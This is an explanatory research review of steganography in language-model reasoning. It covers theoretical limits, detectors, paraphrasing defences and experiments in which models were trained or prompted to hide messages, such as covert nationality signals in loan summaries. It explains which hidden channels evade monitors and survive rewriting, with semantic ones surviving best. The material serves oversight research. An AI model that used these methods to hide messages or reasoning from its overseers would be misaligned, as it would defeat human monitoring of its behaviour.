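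For photographs, the square root law applies in practice, so the amount of information that can be hidden safely grows only with the square root of the image's size. Barni, Campisi and colleagues (2023), in *Information Forensics and Security*, point out that nobody ever knows the statistics of digital media perfectly, so every practical scheme for hiding messages in them is imperfect. But a program that controls a language model's sampling, such as Yan and Murawaki's, can read the probabilities from the model, so its payload grows in proportion to the text's length.

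A model that writes to itself is harder to classify. It doesn't control the sampler, so it can store a result only by making a particular word almost certain. Its word frequencies would look normal only if the stored results happened to require each word about as often as ordinary writing uses it. Ordinary training doesn't select for this match, so a code picked up by accident would probably be imperfectly hidden. A warden with a record of how the model wrote before it acquired the code could then detect the code if the model used it steadily.

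But training also changes a model's style for innocent reasons, which adds to its divergence from an earlier version. A large divergence therefore doesn't show that the model's writing carries a hidden message. If training also penalised detectable traces, the code could become less conspicuous. An overseer should therefore assume that a model's hidden payload can grow in proportion to the length of its reasoning, rather than count on the square root law.

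### A warden with limited computing power

These limits apply even to a warden with unlimited computing power. In *Provably Secure Steganography*, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002) define a weaker standard of security. In their version of the prisoners' problem, the warden's advantage is the difference between the chance of flagging a message with a secret and the chance of flagging an ordinary one. A scheme is secure if this advantage is negligible for every warden whose computing time is at most polynomial, the usual theoretical stand-in for "feasible". The two kinds of text may differ statistically, as long as finding the difference would take too much computation.

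Hopper and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, so do schemes that hide messages so a watcher can't feasibly detect them. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on them, although nobody has proved that they exist. A later version of the paper shows that such schemes require both one-way functions and the ability to sample ordinary messages.

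The paper's construction uses rejection sampling. The sender and receiver share a secret key that assigns bits to every possible message, and the sender draws ordinary messages until one has the bits to be sent. Sending one bit takes two draws on average, ten bits take about a thousand, and twenty take about a million, so a practical sender would hide only a few bits in each message. Redrawing also fails if ordinary messages are too predictable. The paper therefore measures predictability by minimum entropy, which is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of the most likely message. If one message has a probability of 99%, the minimum entropy is 0.014 bits, and the sender will draw that message almost every time.

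Of the theory's assumptions, the secret key fits a language model least well. The warden may know everything else about the scheme. But if a model uses a code it learned in training, the key is somewhere in its weights, which the developer has, so the security proof doesn't cover this case. In practice, such a code is protected because nobody yet knows how to read it out of billions of numbers.

### No trusted sample of innocent reasoning

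Measuring D requires knowing the probabilities of ordinary text. Cachin warned that his definition is only as good as its description of ordinary messages. For example, if ordinary messages are random bits, encrypted messages count as perfectly secure, but no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits.

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) argues that the problem is worse for a model's reasoning. A researcher collecting a sample of innocent reasoning would first have to establish which chains of thought contain nothing hidden, which is what the sample was supposed to help with. Another model's reasoning is a poor substitute, because normal reasoning varies a lot between models and training methods. The paper proposes instead to detect hidden information by its effects on behaviour.

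Research on hidden radio signals shows how much this ignorance can help a sender. Che and colleagues find that the payload can grow in proportion to length if the warden knows the background noise level only to within a range. Sobers and colleagues report that this advantage disappears if the warden can listen to enough silent periods to measure the noise, but returns if the noise level varies randomly from one period to the next. In *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* (2010), Ker still finds a counterpart of the square root law for some wardens with imperfect information, so the result depends on what the warden can learn. An overseer of a reasoning model has no text known to be free of hidden information, and ordinary word frequencies change with the subject.

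In the example of "so" and "thus", suppose the warden knows only that innocent writers choose "so" between 70% and 80% of the time. A hider who would normally choose it 75% of the time can use a fifth of the places for hidden bits and still write "so" 70% of the time. That hides 240 bits in 1,200 places and 24,000 bits in 120,000, and reading more text doesn't help the warden.

The same rough baseline is enough to catch a careless hider. Someone who stored a bit at every place would bring "so" down to 50%, which would be noticeable within a few hundred words. The main reply to the objection is that simple statistical screening can find large deviations from innocent text without an exact description of it. Some checks, such as a search for invisible formatting characters, need no description at all. Screening of this kind makes crude hiding riskier, but a clean result is only weak evidence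 against a code whose effects are smaller than the normal variation between texts.

### How detectors and model judges perform

Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, tested whether screening could catch a code based on the choice between synonyms in short answers written by two small open models. Their detector combined 17 measurements, most of them based on the probability that two other models assigned to the text. A rewriting program then reworded any answer that the detector flagged.

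When the program rewrote every answer, it prevented full recovery of 103 of 104 hidden messages. When it rewrote only the answers flagged by a detector set to raise few false alarms, it prevented full recovery of just one. The detector must therefore have missed at least 102 messages that rewriting would have stopped. With a more sensitive setting, the system stopped more messages but also altered 35 of 104 answers that contained nothing hidden.

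These answers were only about 64 or 256 tokens long, which gave the detector little evidence, and pooling many answers from the same source might have helped. However, the researchers had a trusted sample of clean answers from the same models, which a real overseer of a model's own reasoning would lack. Dimgba and Williams also note that trained detectors lose accuracy on codes and kinds of text that weren't in their training data. Detectors built to tell human writing from machine writing don't solve the problem either, because a machine wrote both the clean and the encoded answers.

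False alarms matter more when hidden messages are rare. If one answer in a thousand contains a hidden message, a detector that flags a third of clean answers would raise more than 300 false alarms for each message it found, even if it found them all. A false alarm rate of 1% would reduce that to about ten, but only if the detector still caught the messages, which this one did not.

Some researchers instead ask a second language model whether a chain of thought looks suspicious or illegible. Anwar and colleagues argue that this approach both flags harmless text and misses hidden information. Odd text can be a harmless by-product of training. They reproduce a strangely worded passage from OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and conclude that it could be either a quirk of this kind or an attempt at encoded reasoning. Nobody has a reliable way to check whether flagging such a passage is a false alarm.

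Text that looks normal can carry hidden information. If a scheme for hiding messages is perfectly secure, any judge that sees only the text must flag ordinary texts and texts with hidden messages at the same rate. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary texts will therefore miss 95% of those with hidden messages, however capable it is. Researchers can measure a judge's error rates on codes they have planted, but those rates may not hold for a code that a model has learned on its own.

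## How much does paraphrasing remove?

An overseer who can't tell which texts carry hidden information can paraphrase all of them. How well this works depends on how much hidden information remains afterward.

### Rewriting cannot add information

The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, gives the overseer one guarantee. Let M be a hidden message, A₁ the text that carries it and A₂ the paraphrase. If the paraphraser learns about M only through A₁, then

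I(M; A₂) ≤ I(M; A₁)

In an earlier example, an editor who swapped "so" and "thus" one time in ten left 0.53 bits per word. If a second editor does the same to the first editor's text, the word ends up wrong 18% of the time rather than 20%, because the second swap sometimes undoes the first. This leaves 0.32 bits per word, and no decoder can recover the rest.

But the inequality doesn't guarantee that rewriting removes anything. An editor who swapped the two words every time would remove no information, because the receiver could swap them back. To remove information, a paraphraser has to choose some wording at random or give different texts the same wording.

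### How much survives a warden with limits

Wang and Moulin calculate the capacity that remains when an active warden may alter a text, but only up to a limit. A distortion function scores how different two symbols are, and the warden may make any random changes whose average distortion is at most D₂. The sender has to choose a code that works against whichever permitted changes do the most damage. If the sender is free to write any text with ordinary statistics, as a language model is, the capacity per symbol is

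C = min I(X; Y)

where X is the symbol sent, Y is what arrives, and the minimum is over all the changes that the limit allows. With no changes allowed, Y equals X and the capacity is simply the entropy of ordinary text.

In the worked example, the text is a string of random zeros and ones, and the distortion D₂ is the share of symbols that the warden flips. The capacity is 1 − h(D₂) bits per symbol, where h(p) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities p and 1 − p. Flipping 10% of the symbols leaves 0.53 bits per symbol, flipping 20% leaves 0.28, and flipping 40% leaves 0.03. The warden has to flip half the symbols to remove all the hidden information. A sender who must start from a given cover text can hide less. If that sender may change 30% of the symbols and the warden 10%, the capacity is h(0.3) − h(0.1), or 0.41 bits per symbol.

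A paraphraser is limited differently, because it may change the wording but must keep the meaning. We can express this in Wang and Moulin's terms by assigning two texts zero distortion if they mean the same thing and a prohibitive distortion if they don't. A paraphraser then removes the most information by choosing new wording without regard to the old, so that the paraphrase depends on the original only through its meaning. The information left is H(meaning), the entropy of the meaning, and no rewriting that keeps the meaning can leave less. In the earlier example of the prime number, two of the three bits remain.

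Applying this theory to text loses a good deal. Wang and Moulin treat symbols as independent and average the distortion over them, but changes in meaning don't add up word by word. Deleting "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, and a good paraphrase can keep the meaning while changing nearly every word. People also disagree about whether two texts mean the same thing. Unlike the ideal paraphraser, a real one may copy phrases from the original, which preserves information in the wording, or drop details, which removes some of the meaning. So the theory explains what paraphrasing can and can't do, but it doesn't give a number of bits for English prose.

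### The encoder, the paraphraser and the decoder

Roger and Greenblatt set up a game to measure how much hidden information survives paraphrasing, and later work has built on it. An encoder receives a question and a random string of bits, and must hide the bits in its answer. A paraphraser rewrites the answer. A decoder then sees the question and the rewritten answer, and tries to recover the string.

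A judge also scores the answer before and after rewriting. Training would probably remove a code that made answers noticeably worse, and an overseer wouldn't want a paraphraser that ruined good answers.

The researchers built six encoders rather than waiting for a model to invent one. Two adapted watermarking, which shifts a model's word probabilities so that its text can be identified later. These ran on Llama-2-7B-Chat because they need access to the probabilities. The other four used prompts that told GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4 to hide the message, using either a set method or one the model came up with. The researchers expected these encoders to outperform an unaided model, so the amount of information that survived paraphrasing would be more likely to overstate the risk than understate it.

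GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased the answers, which usually came from the stronger GPT-4. The overseer wants a paraphraser too weak to use the code, because one that could read the hidden message might also preserve it. Roger and Greenblatt hoped that such a model could still paraphrase well, since rewriting an answer is often easier than producing it.

The experiments used two paraphrasers. The plain one kept all the information in the answer. The context-aware one was also given the question and kept only the information relevant to it. Both sampled their wording at random.

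The paraphraser should also have the advantage of adapting to a fixed model. Roger and Greenblatt argue that in practice an overseer would train it after the developer had frozen the suspect model's weights, so the model could not adapt in return. They therefore left out codes that exploit a quirk of one particular paraphraser, because they expected training to fix the quirk. They didn't do this training themselves, but research on watermarks gives the idea some support. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025) reports that marks which partly survived ordinary paraphrasing did not survive a paraphraser tuned to remove marks of that family. The advantage would disappear if the developer kept training the model with the paraphraser in place, because training could then favour codes that survive paraphrasing.

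The researchers took the questions from the same two datasets they used to measure entropy. They used 256 instructions from AlpacaEval, which are often open-ended and leave many ways to hide information, and 254 mathematics problems from AQUA-RAT, where a paraphraser can preserve most of an answer's value by keeping a few key steps. GPT-4 judged each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. For the mathematics problems, it judged only how good the working looked, not whether the final answer was right.

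### From recovered strings to bits

If the string has n bits and the decoder gets it exactly right with frequency f, Roger and Greenblatt's estimate of the capacity is

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

The formula starts with the n bits that the decoder outputs and subtracts the remaining uncertainty about the true string. If the decoder recovers a 4-bit message half the time, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether its output is right. When the output is wrong, the true string could be any of the other 15, which is 3.91 bits of uncertainty. That happens half the time, so it adds 1.95 bits on average. The capacity is therefore 4 − 1 − 1.95, or about 1.05 bits.

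| How often the decoder recovers a 4-bit message | Estimated capacity |
| --- | --- |
| 1 time in 16 (chance) | 0 bits |
| 25% | 0.26 bits |
| 50% | 1.05 bits |
| 75% | 2.21 bits |
| 100% | 4 bits |

For long messages, the capacity is close to f × n. The researchers also estimated it in two other ways and reached the same conclusions.

Estimates of how much paraphrasing removes depend on the decoder, because a weak decoder can miss information that is still in the text. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three smaller models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hide short messages in 7,200 answers, without any paraphrasing. In 168 cases, the decoding model failed to recover a message that a simple program could reconstruct. Given the same 158 texts, nearly all written by Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 157 messages and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered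 one. A model may therefore recover more from its own writing than an outside decoder's results suggest.

### About three bits per kilobyte

Before paraphrasing, some of Roger and Greenblatt's codes conveyed several bits per answer with no visible loss of quality. Paraphrasing nearly always reduced this to less than 2 bits, and only the codes that damaged the answers most conveyed more than 1 bit. The shortest answers averaged about 750 bytes, so 2 bits per answer is about 2.7 bits per kilobyte, close to the paper's headline result of 3. That result assumes the context-aware paraphraser and a penalty for answers that look abnormal.

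Llama's answers had 600 to 650 bits of entropy per kilobyte, about 200 times as much as got through the paraphraser. That entropy is the most the text could have held, so the ratio doesn't mean that the paraphraser removed 199 of every 200 hidden bits. The prompted encoders never tried to hide more than 30 bits in an answer. The experiment didn't test whether paraphrasing would stop a prompted code that used most of the available entropy.

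Even when the average is 2 bits, some longer messages can arrive intact. By the formula, a 30-bit message that arrives intact in 8% of answers and is completely scrambled in the rest has a capacity of 2 bits. The average is the right figure for an overseer who worries about long hidden computations, but an 8% success rate is not very reassuring to one who worries about a single dangerous message.

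On the mathematics problems, GPT-4's working kept almost all of its advantage in quality after GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased it. The paraphrased version also scored better than working that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote from scratch with GPT-4's final answer as a hint, so the paraphraser was not just solving the problem again. On the open-ended instructions, paraphrasing reduced the quality score by 8%. At October 2023 prices and speeds, it would have added about 5% to the cost of running GPT-4 and 50% to the waiting time.

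However, the quality score may miss some of the damage from paraphrasing. In one of the paper's sample answers, the model multiplies 1/52 by 1/4 and gets 1/20, and the paraphrase corrects the final answer to 1/208. An overseer who read only the paraphrase would not know that the model had made a mistake, and a model that had to continue from the paraphrase would be building on reasoning that was not its own.

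### Messages that have to be noticed

Rewording removes many codes even if the paraphraser doesn't detect them. Other codes put the message in a detail that a paraphraser would normally keep, such as an invented name. To remove such a message, the paraphraser has to identify the detail as unimportant.

To catch hidden codes, Roger and Greenblatt had GPT-3.5-Turbo rate how suspicious each answer looked, and penalised those that scored above the middle of the scale. The filter caught the most blatant codes. But when they adapted one of these codes to pass the filter, it still got an average of 2 bits per answer through the paraphraser, with only a small loss of quality.

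They explain this with a short calculation. Suppose each answer hides n bits, and the model and the paraphraser each notice the hidden message with probability q, independently of each other. The message gets through when the model notices it and the paraphraser doesn't, which happens with probability q(1 − q). The capacity is therefore about

nq(1 − q)

If each message carries 30 bits and the model and the paraphraser each detect half of the messages (q = 50%), an average of 7.5 bits per answer get through. This falls to 2.7 bits when both detect 90% of messages, and to 0.3 bits at 99%. A paraphraser that is as good at detecting messages as the model can therefore still let a lot through. This happens because the paraphraser misses some messages that the model detects, and nothing would get through if they always missed the same ones.

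This complicates the proposal to use a weaker model. If the model notices 90% of the messages and the paraphraser only 50%, the same calculation gives 30 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 13.5 bits per answer. The overseer wants a paraphraser that is too weak to use a code but able to notice where one might be, and such a model may not always exist. Roger and Greenblatt acknowledge a version of this problem, which is that paraphrasing may damage the answers too much to be practical if the best model in use is far more capable than the best model that can't do steganography.

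### What the figure means for a long chain of thought

Three bits per kilobyte adds up over a long chain of thought. A 4-kilobyte chain of thought (about 1,000 tokens) could carry 12 hidden bits past the paraphraser, which is only enough to pick one of 4,096 options agreed in advance. A 400-kilobyte chain of thought (about 100,000 tokens) could carry 1,200 bits. The best compression of English takes roughly 0.8 bits per character, so 1,200 bits could in principle hold a note of about 250 words.

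To get the note through, the sender would need an excellent compressor and an error-correcting code that spread the message across the whole text. A model that had only drifted into odd habits of wording would fall far short of this. But the calculation shows that an overseer can't judge the defence by its rate alone, because the total that gets through also depends on how much text a later stage reads, which the overseer can limit.

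Hidden reasoning is harder than sending a hidden message, because the model needs its intermediate results as it goes. That is why Roger and Greenblatt want to paraphrase a long chain of thought at several points. The seven-bit record of the five cups fits in about eleven bytes of unparaphrased text. If paraphrasing left only 3 bits per kilobyte, the same record would need about 2,300 bytes.

The defence works only at the points where the paraphraser rewrites the text, though. A kilobyte of text that has not yet been rewritten has enough entropy for about 90 such records, so the model might update its record dozens of times before the latest one has to survive a paraphrase. Rewriting shorter pieces would help, but a paraphraser has very few ways to reword a short phrase. For the defence to work, the model must also continue from the rewritten text without its stored activations, which would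 preserve traces of the original wording.

Roger and Greenblatt conclude that a limit of 3 bits per kilobyte would make encoded reasoning "mostly useless". That seems right for long computations if the overseer rewrites often enough, but it doesn't follow for single-bit signals.

### Does the result hold for other codes and stronger models?

Roger and Greenblatt acknowledge that they used only one set of instructions and one set of mathematics problems, and they suspect that code and scientific papers would be harder to paraphrase. A weak paraphraser might be unable to determine whether two function calls in a program can be safely swapped, so it would have to leave their order, and any message hidden in it, unchanged. It might also detect that a choice could hide information, such as which large prime number to use for cryptography, but be unable to make a good alternative choice. The encoding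 schemes they tested were also fairly simple, and they expected better ones to follow.

Later work on watermarks also finds that paraphrasing badly damages hidden messages. Some watermarks carry a message of several bits, such as which model wrote the text, and their designers routinely test whether it survives paraphrasing. When *StealthInk* (2025) tested schemes with 24 bits in 300 tokens, paraphrasing markedly reduced the accuracy of every one. A decoder that gets most bits right may still recover very little information. Suppose it got each bit right 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. If its errors were independent and equally likely for 0s and 1s, all 24 bits together would convey only 0.7 bits of information.

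*CORE-BREW* (2026) states that sufficiently aggressive rewriting can destroy most watermarks of this type, including its own. This is useful evidence because the designers wanted their messages to survive. But these watermarks depend on the choice of individual words, which is what a paraphraser changes.

Other codes survive paraphrasing better. *Robust Steganography from Large Language Models* (2025) describes schemes designed to let a receiver recover the message after paraphrasing. Zhou and May (2026) found in *Conceptual Steganography* that, with recent open-weight models, messages averaging four to six bits often survived a standard paraphrase, though the rate varied widely with the paraphrasing model. Three bits per kilobyte is therefore an estimate for the codes Roger and Greenblatt tried, and an overseer shouldn't treat it as an upper limit for current models.

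Anwar and colleagues tested how reliably a single hidden bit survives paraphrasing. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarise loan applications while secretly indicating whether the applicant was English or Welsh, and to read the signal back. They used six codes, all of which worked perfectly before paraphrasing. The same model without this training then paraphrased 1,000 summaries for each code, following either a mild instruction or an aggressive one to disrupt every possible hidden channel.

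The mild paraphraser fully removed only one of the six codes. For the other five, the decoder was still right 84% to 100% of the time. The aggressive paraphraser cut the decoder's accuracy to between 38% and 74% for the four codes that relied on format or wording, but left it at 95% or more for the two that relied on the summary's content.

These results conflict with the earlier ones less than they seem to. Each summary carried only one bit, which is within the 2 bits per answer that Roger and Greenblatt's paraphraser sometimes let through. The experiment also shows that this bit can survive paraphrasing reliably. The researchers planted the codes by training on clean examples, which may have made them easier to preserve than codes a model would pick up by itself. Anwar and colleagues say their results show only that paraphrasing can fail.

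The aggressive paraphraser also did more damage to the text. The untrained model that wrote the paraphrases compared a sample of them with the originals, and judged that the aggressive version had damaged the content of 12% to 24% of summaries, depending on the code, and the mild version about 3% overall. One paraphrase turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly ones, and another changed twelve years in a job to "a decade and a half". To see whether such errors mattered, the researchers had a model decide on 2,000 applications from summaries that contained no code. After aggressive paraphrasing, its accuracy on applications it should have rejected fell from 67% to 59%, while its accuracy on those it should have accepted rose from 71% to 74%. The paraphraser tended to blur or drop the specific figures that counted against an applicant.

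## Why does some information survive a paraphrase?

The two loan codes that survived aggressive paraphrasing both relied on what the summaries said about an applicant, which the paraphraser had instructions to preserve.

### Formatting, wording and meaning

Anwar and colleagues classify hidden channels as structural, syntactic or semantic, depending on whether the text's formatting, wording or meaning carries the signal.

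A formatting channel uses the way a text is laid out or stored, such as its spacing, invisible characters, or letters from another alphabet that look like ordinary ones. Reading the text aloud would remove the signal entirely. A wording channel uses choices between expressions with the same meaning, such as "so" and "thus". It would survive reading aloud, but translation into French would destroy most of it. A semantic channel uses the choice of which facts to include, which example to give, or whether to describe a situation favourably, and it would survive translation too. *Semantic Steganography* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) hides messages in the choice of which people and places a text mentions.

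A simple program can remove a formatting channel without understanding the text, by converting it to standard characters and a standard layout. Removing a wording channel requires a paraphraser that can tell which expressions are interchangeable, which is sometimes hard to judge. A paraphraser might treat the hedge in "the loan may be risky" as filler and write "the loan is risky." Sheffield and colleagues note that rewording a model's reasoning can moderately reduce the model's performance, for example by removing hedge words. Roger and Greenblatt expect paraphrasing to damage poems, because much of a poem's value is in its exact wording.

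### What a faithful paraphraser has to keep

Suppose a receiver can recover a hidden message S from the meaning of a text alone. Write m(A) for the meaning of text A, and g for the code that turns meanings into messages. For the original text A₁,

S = g(m(A₁))

If the paraphrase A₂ has the same meaning as A₁, then m(A₂) = m(A₁), so g(m(A₂)) is also S, and the receiver still recovers the message.

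In the earlier example, a model hides two bits by choosing 7, 11, 13 or 17 to illustrate a prime number. If it writes "take 13", every faithful paraphrase must also give 13. Even a highly capable paraphraser that knows the code can't remove the hidden message without changing the text's visible meaning.

After an ideal paraphrase, a text can carry no more hidden information than the entropy of its meaning. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) refines this limit to H(meaning | context), the entropy of the meaning for someone who already knows the context. A correct answer to "what is 7 × 8?" has almost no freedom of meaning, so the limit is close to zero. If a model is asked to name a famous scientist and would choose among 256 with equal probability, the limit is eight bits.

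The same argument makes paraphrasing a poor test for hidden information. Denamganaï proposes to look for secret codes between AI agents by rewording a message and checking whether the intended recipient then acts differently. The test detected a code in the wording, but Denamganaï shows that it would miss one in the meaning. Similarly, if an overseer paraphrases a model's reasoning and the model's performance doesn't fall, either the reasoning held no hidden information or the hidden information survived. Anwar and colleagues point out that a fall in performance is also ambiguous, because the paraphraser may have removed a code or damaged ordinary reasoning.

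### Does the argument need a perfect paraphraser?

Strictly, the argument applies only to a paraphraser that keeps all of the meaning. Real paraphrasers lose some of it, but that doesn't necessarily remove the hidden message.

Suppose a writer summarizes an applicant in five points and gives all five the same slant to signal a single bit. A careless paraphraser reverses the slant of each point one time in five, independently. A receiver who goes by the majority will still get the bit right 94% of the time. If the writer had used the five points to send five separate bits, all five would arrive intact only 33% of the time. Accidental changes are therefore much less likely to corrupt the message in a semantic channel that repeats one bit than in one that carries as many bits as possible.

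A paraphraser can remove more hidden information by deliberately discarding some of the meaning. If the user only wanted some prime number, a trusted paraphraser could replace 13 with a random prime, removing both hidden bits while leaving the answer just as useful. Sheffield and colleagues describe a strong paraphraser that could replace a 20-digit number with a different random one if the number wasn't clearly derived from anything else in the context. This could remove about 66 hidden bits, the most that 20 freely chosen digits can hold. But if the number was actually the result of an earlier calculation, replacing it would ruin the reasoning.

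The hidden information that survives therefore depends on what the paraphraser must preserve. A paraphraser that must keep every statement also keeps all the information hidden in what those statements mean. If it only has to keep the text useful, it can remove some of that information by dropping statements the task doesn't need, but it must first identify them.

### The loan summaries, channel by channel

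The loan experiment by Anwar and colleagues directly compares the three types of channel. The trained model summarized each loan application and then, in a separate run, decided whether to approve the loan using only the summary. The researchers designed the data so that the applicant's nationality always determined the correct decision, while finances predicted it only about 70% of the time. A reader who couldn't learn the nationality was therefore limited to about 70% accuracy, so accuracy well above that had to come from the hidden signal.

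There were two codes of each type. For each type, the table shows the model's accuracy after paraphrasing and the steganographic gap. The gap is how much more a text helps the model suspected of hiding information than it helps a comparable trusted model, measured here in percentage points of accuracy.

| Where the signal was | Accuracy after mild paraphrase | Accuracy after aggressive paraphrase | Gap before paraphrasing | Gap after mild paraphrase | Gap after aggressive paraphrase |
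| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formatting, code A | 100% | 61% | 52 | 51 | 13 |
| Formatting, code B | 96% | 74% | 34 | 29 | 8 |
| Wording, code A | 84% | 38% | 28 | 12 | −32 |
| Wording, code B | 50% | 52% | 27 | −23 | −21 |
| Meaning, code A | 100% | 95% | 48 | 47 | 42 |
| Meaning, code B | 100% | 100% | 28 | 29 | 30 |

The mild paraphraser's poor results on formatting and wording reflect its instructions more than paraphrasing in general. The researchers adapted those instructions from a prompt for mathematical reasoning, which required the paraphraser to keep the original's structure and every detail. Between 46% and 74% of the adjacent word pairs in its output matched the original. The aggressive paraphraser was allowed to restructure freely.

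The semantic codes survived even though the aggressive paraphraser rewrote those summaries just as thoroughly. About 68% of adjacent word pairs in the paraphrases were new for one code and 83% for the other, yet the decoder's accuracy barely fell. An overseer therefore can't use how different the new text looks to judge how much hidden information a paraphraser has removed.

The aggressive paraphraser also damaged the content of 16% of summaries overall, and of 19% and 14% for the two semantic codes. The errors were mostly in particular figures and details, whereas the signal ran through the whole summary. As in the five-point example, scattered damage leaves the majority intact.

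A little information survived the paraphrase in one of the wording codes, where accuracy was 38%. Guessing would give 50%, so a receiver who reversed every decision would have been right 62% of the time. When the paraphraser replaces a word with a synonym, it may often choose the other word of a pair that the code uses, although the experiment doesn't establish that this was the cause.

### What the gap registered

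To measure the gap, the researchers trained a second copy of the model to make loan decisions from 1,500 ordinary summaries, which contained no codes. On new ordinary summaries it was right 68% of the time, close to the best possible accuracy for a reader who doesn't know the applicant's nationality.

After aggressive paraphrasing, the gap was still 42 and 30 points for the two semantic codes, so it revealed both channels that had survived. For the other four, it shrank or turned negative. A negative gap means that the trained model did worse than the trusted one. Presumably the trained model had learned to rely on the code and make little use of the applicant's finances, so it had less information to use once paraphrasing removed the code.

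The gap has an advantage over accuracy alone because damage to ordinary content should lower both models' accuracy. In this experiment, the trusted model's accuracy on the coded summaries changed by at most 2.7 points under either paraphraser, so nearly all the change in the gap came from the trained model.

Two of the initial gaps are larger than the roughly 30 points expected from the design. On formatting code A, the trusted model was right only 48% of the time, apparently because these summaries were longer and more analytical than the ones it had trained on. When the researchers let it rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose to 65%, which would reduce the gap to about 35 points. Rewriting didn't help with semantic code A, where some summaries contained claims with no basis in the application. The trained model had learned to ignore these claims and the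 trusted model hadn't, so that gap measures misleading information as well as hidden information.

The experiment is strong evidence that a semantic channel can survive paraphrasing, but weaker evidence that a code a model developed by itself would survive. The researchers planted known codes one at a time in a synthetic setting, whereas a model might combine several channels, including types nobody has thought of.

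### How much freedom a task leaves

Loan summaries give a writer unusual freedom. In the invented data, the only useful financial fact was whether income exceeded expenses, which takes one bit to state. But the instructions called for the most relevant factors, and a natural summary discusses income, loan size, employment, education and age. If the writer can present each of these five favourably or unfavourably, there are 32 combinations, or five bits, not counting choices about what to leave out. A paraphraser told to keep every claim and the tone must preserve all five choices.

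Mathematics is more constrained, because each step has to follow from the ones before it and a false step will often lead to a wrong answer. But Anwar and colleagues note that the approach a model tries first can still be a signal. If a problem has four equally natural starting points, the choice between them can hold two bits. If the solution also needs three independent calculations, they can be done in six different orders, which adds about 2.6 bits.

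These choices add up in long reasoning, where a model tries ideas, abandons some and checks others. The most uncertain tokens in the Qwen model's reasoning came at such turning points, so much of the entropy in a chain of thought may be in decisions about what to do next. A faithful paraphraser would preserve those decisions. Only some of that entropy can be used to hide information, because a model that always chose the direction that encoded its message would sometimes have to choose a bad one.

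Experiments suggest that mathematical reasoning can also carry hidden information that survives a paraphrase. Using mathematics and science questions, Zhou and May found that information carried by the choice of reasoning steps survived paraphrasing better than information carried by keywords.

### Choices that a weak paraphraser can't remake

Some information survives because the paraphraser can't replace what the model chose, even though a different choice would have worked just as well. Roger and Greenblatt predicted several such cases, including the large primes and function calls mentioned earlier. They didn't test them, but their reasoning is persuasive.

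Sometimes the paraphraser understands the text but can't write a good alternative. When a model illustrates an abstract idea, its choice of example could hold several bits. To remove them, the paraphraser would have to find another example that fits equally well, which may be almost as hard as writing the original explanation. A large prime number for cryptography could hold far more. There are about 2¹⁰¹³ primes that are 1,024 binary digits long, so a free choice of one could hold over 1,000 bits. Paraphrased text that carries 3 bits per kilobyte would have to be about 340 kilobytes long to hold the same message.

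The prime number is easier to replace than the example, because ordinary software can quickly generate a new random prime. A weak paraphraser with access to that software could substitute a new prime, as long as it also updated everything calculated from the original. No comparable tool exists for finding a new example of an abstract idea.

The order of function calls can also carry a lot of information. Ten calls that would work in any order can be arranged in about 3.6 million ways, enough to encode nearly 22 bits. A paraphraser could remove this information by shuffling the calls, but only if it knew that no call depended on a change another call had made elsewhere in the program.

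A stronger paraphraser would handle more of these cases, but the overseer might have less reason to trust it. Instead, Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising answers that avoid the standard example or the standard way of writing code, so that fewer free choices reach the paraphraser.

Neither approach helps much with choices that determine how good the answer is. Suppose a strong model picks one of four methods for a proof, and only that method works. The choice could carry two hidden bits if the model had found all four equally promising, and a paraphraser could remove those bits only by picking a method itself. The paraphraser would then be using its own weaker judgement to solve the problem, and the overseer would lose the benefit of the stronger model's reasoning.

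## Can hidden information be measured by the use a model makes of it?

A code that relies on a text's meaning can survive paraphrasing and go unnoticed by a reader looking for oddities. But hidden information only matters if the model uses it later. An overseer can test for that use by giving the same text to the suspected model and a trusted one, then checking which model it helps more.

### Information that a particular reader can use

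Shannon's measures assume a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use RSA, a common form of encryption, to show why this can be misleading. The encryption key is public, and anyone with unlimited computing power could use it to work out the original message. The encrypted message therefore has as much Shannon information about the sender's plans as the original, but in practice it is useless to anyone without the secret key.

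They define information relative to a reader instead. Let V be the set of methods that the reader could use to predict an answer Y, with or without a text Z. The reader's uncertainty, H_V, is the lowest average of −log₂ p that any of these methods achieves, where p is the probability it gives to the correct answer. The usable information in the text is the amount by which reading it reduces this uncertainty:

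I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

Suppose a message settles a yes-or-no question, and a reader who hasn't seen it gives each answer a probability of 50%, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the reader always gives the correct answer a probability of 90% after reading the message, the uncertainty falls to 0.15 bits, so the message holds 0.85 bits of usable information. An encrypted copy leaves the reader at 50%, so it holds no usable information. Decrypting the copy with the key restores the 0.85 bits.

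Decryption has increased the usable information, which Xu and colleagues call a violation of the data-processing inequality, the rule that processing a text can't add information. *Data Checklist* (2024) more carefully points out that processing creates no new information but can make existing information easier to use. The inequality still holds for Shannon information, but it applies to usable information only for an unlimited reader, for whom the two are the same.

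This makes usable information a good measure for a chain of thought. Like the prime factors of 8,051, a chain of thought can save work for a reader with limited computing power without adding any Shannon information. If the model writes its reasoning in a private code, only readers who know the code get that help.

### Four accuracies and a subtraction

Anwar and colleagues replace the logarithm with whatever score the overseer cares about, usually accuracy. They argue that comparing probabilities between models is unreliable, partly because models differ in style.

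The suspected model and the trusted model each answer a set of questions twice, first without the text and then with it. They have to answer immediately, so neither can do any further working in writing. The rest is subtraction:

gain = accuracy with the text − accuracy without it

steganographic gap = suspected model's gain − trusted model's gain

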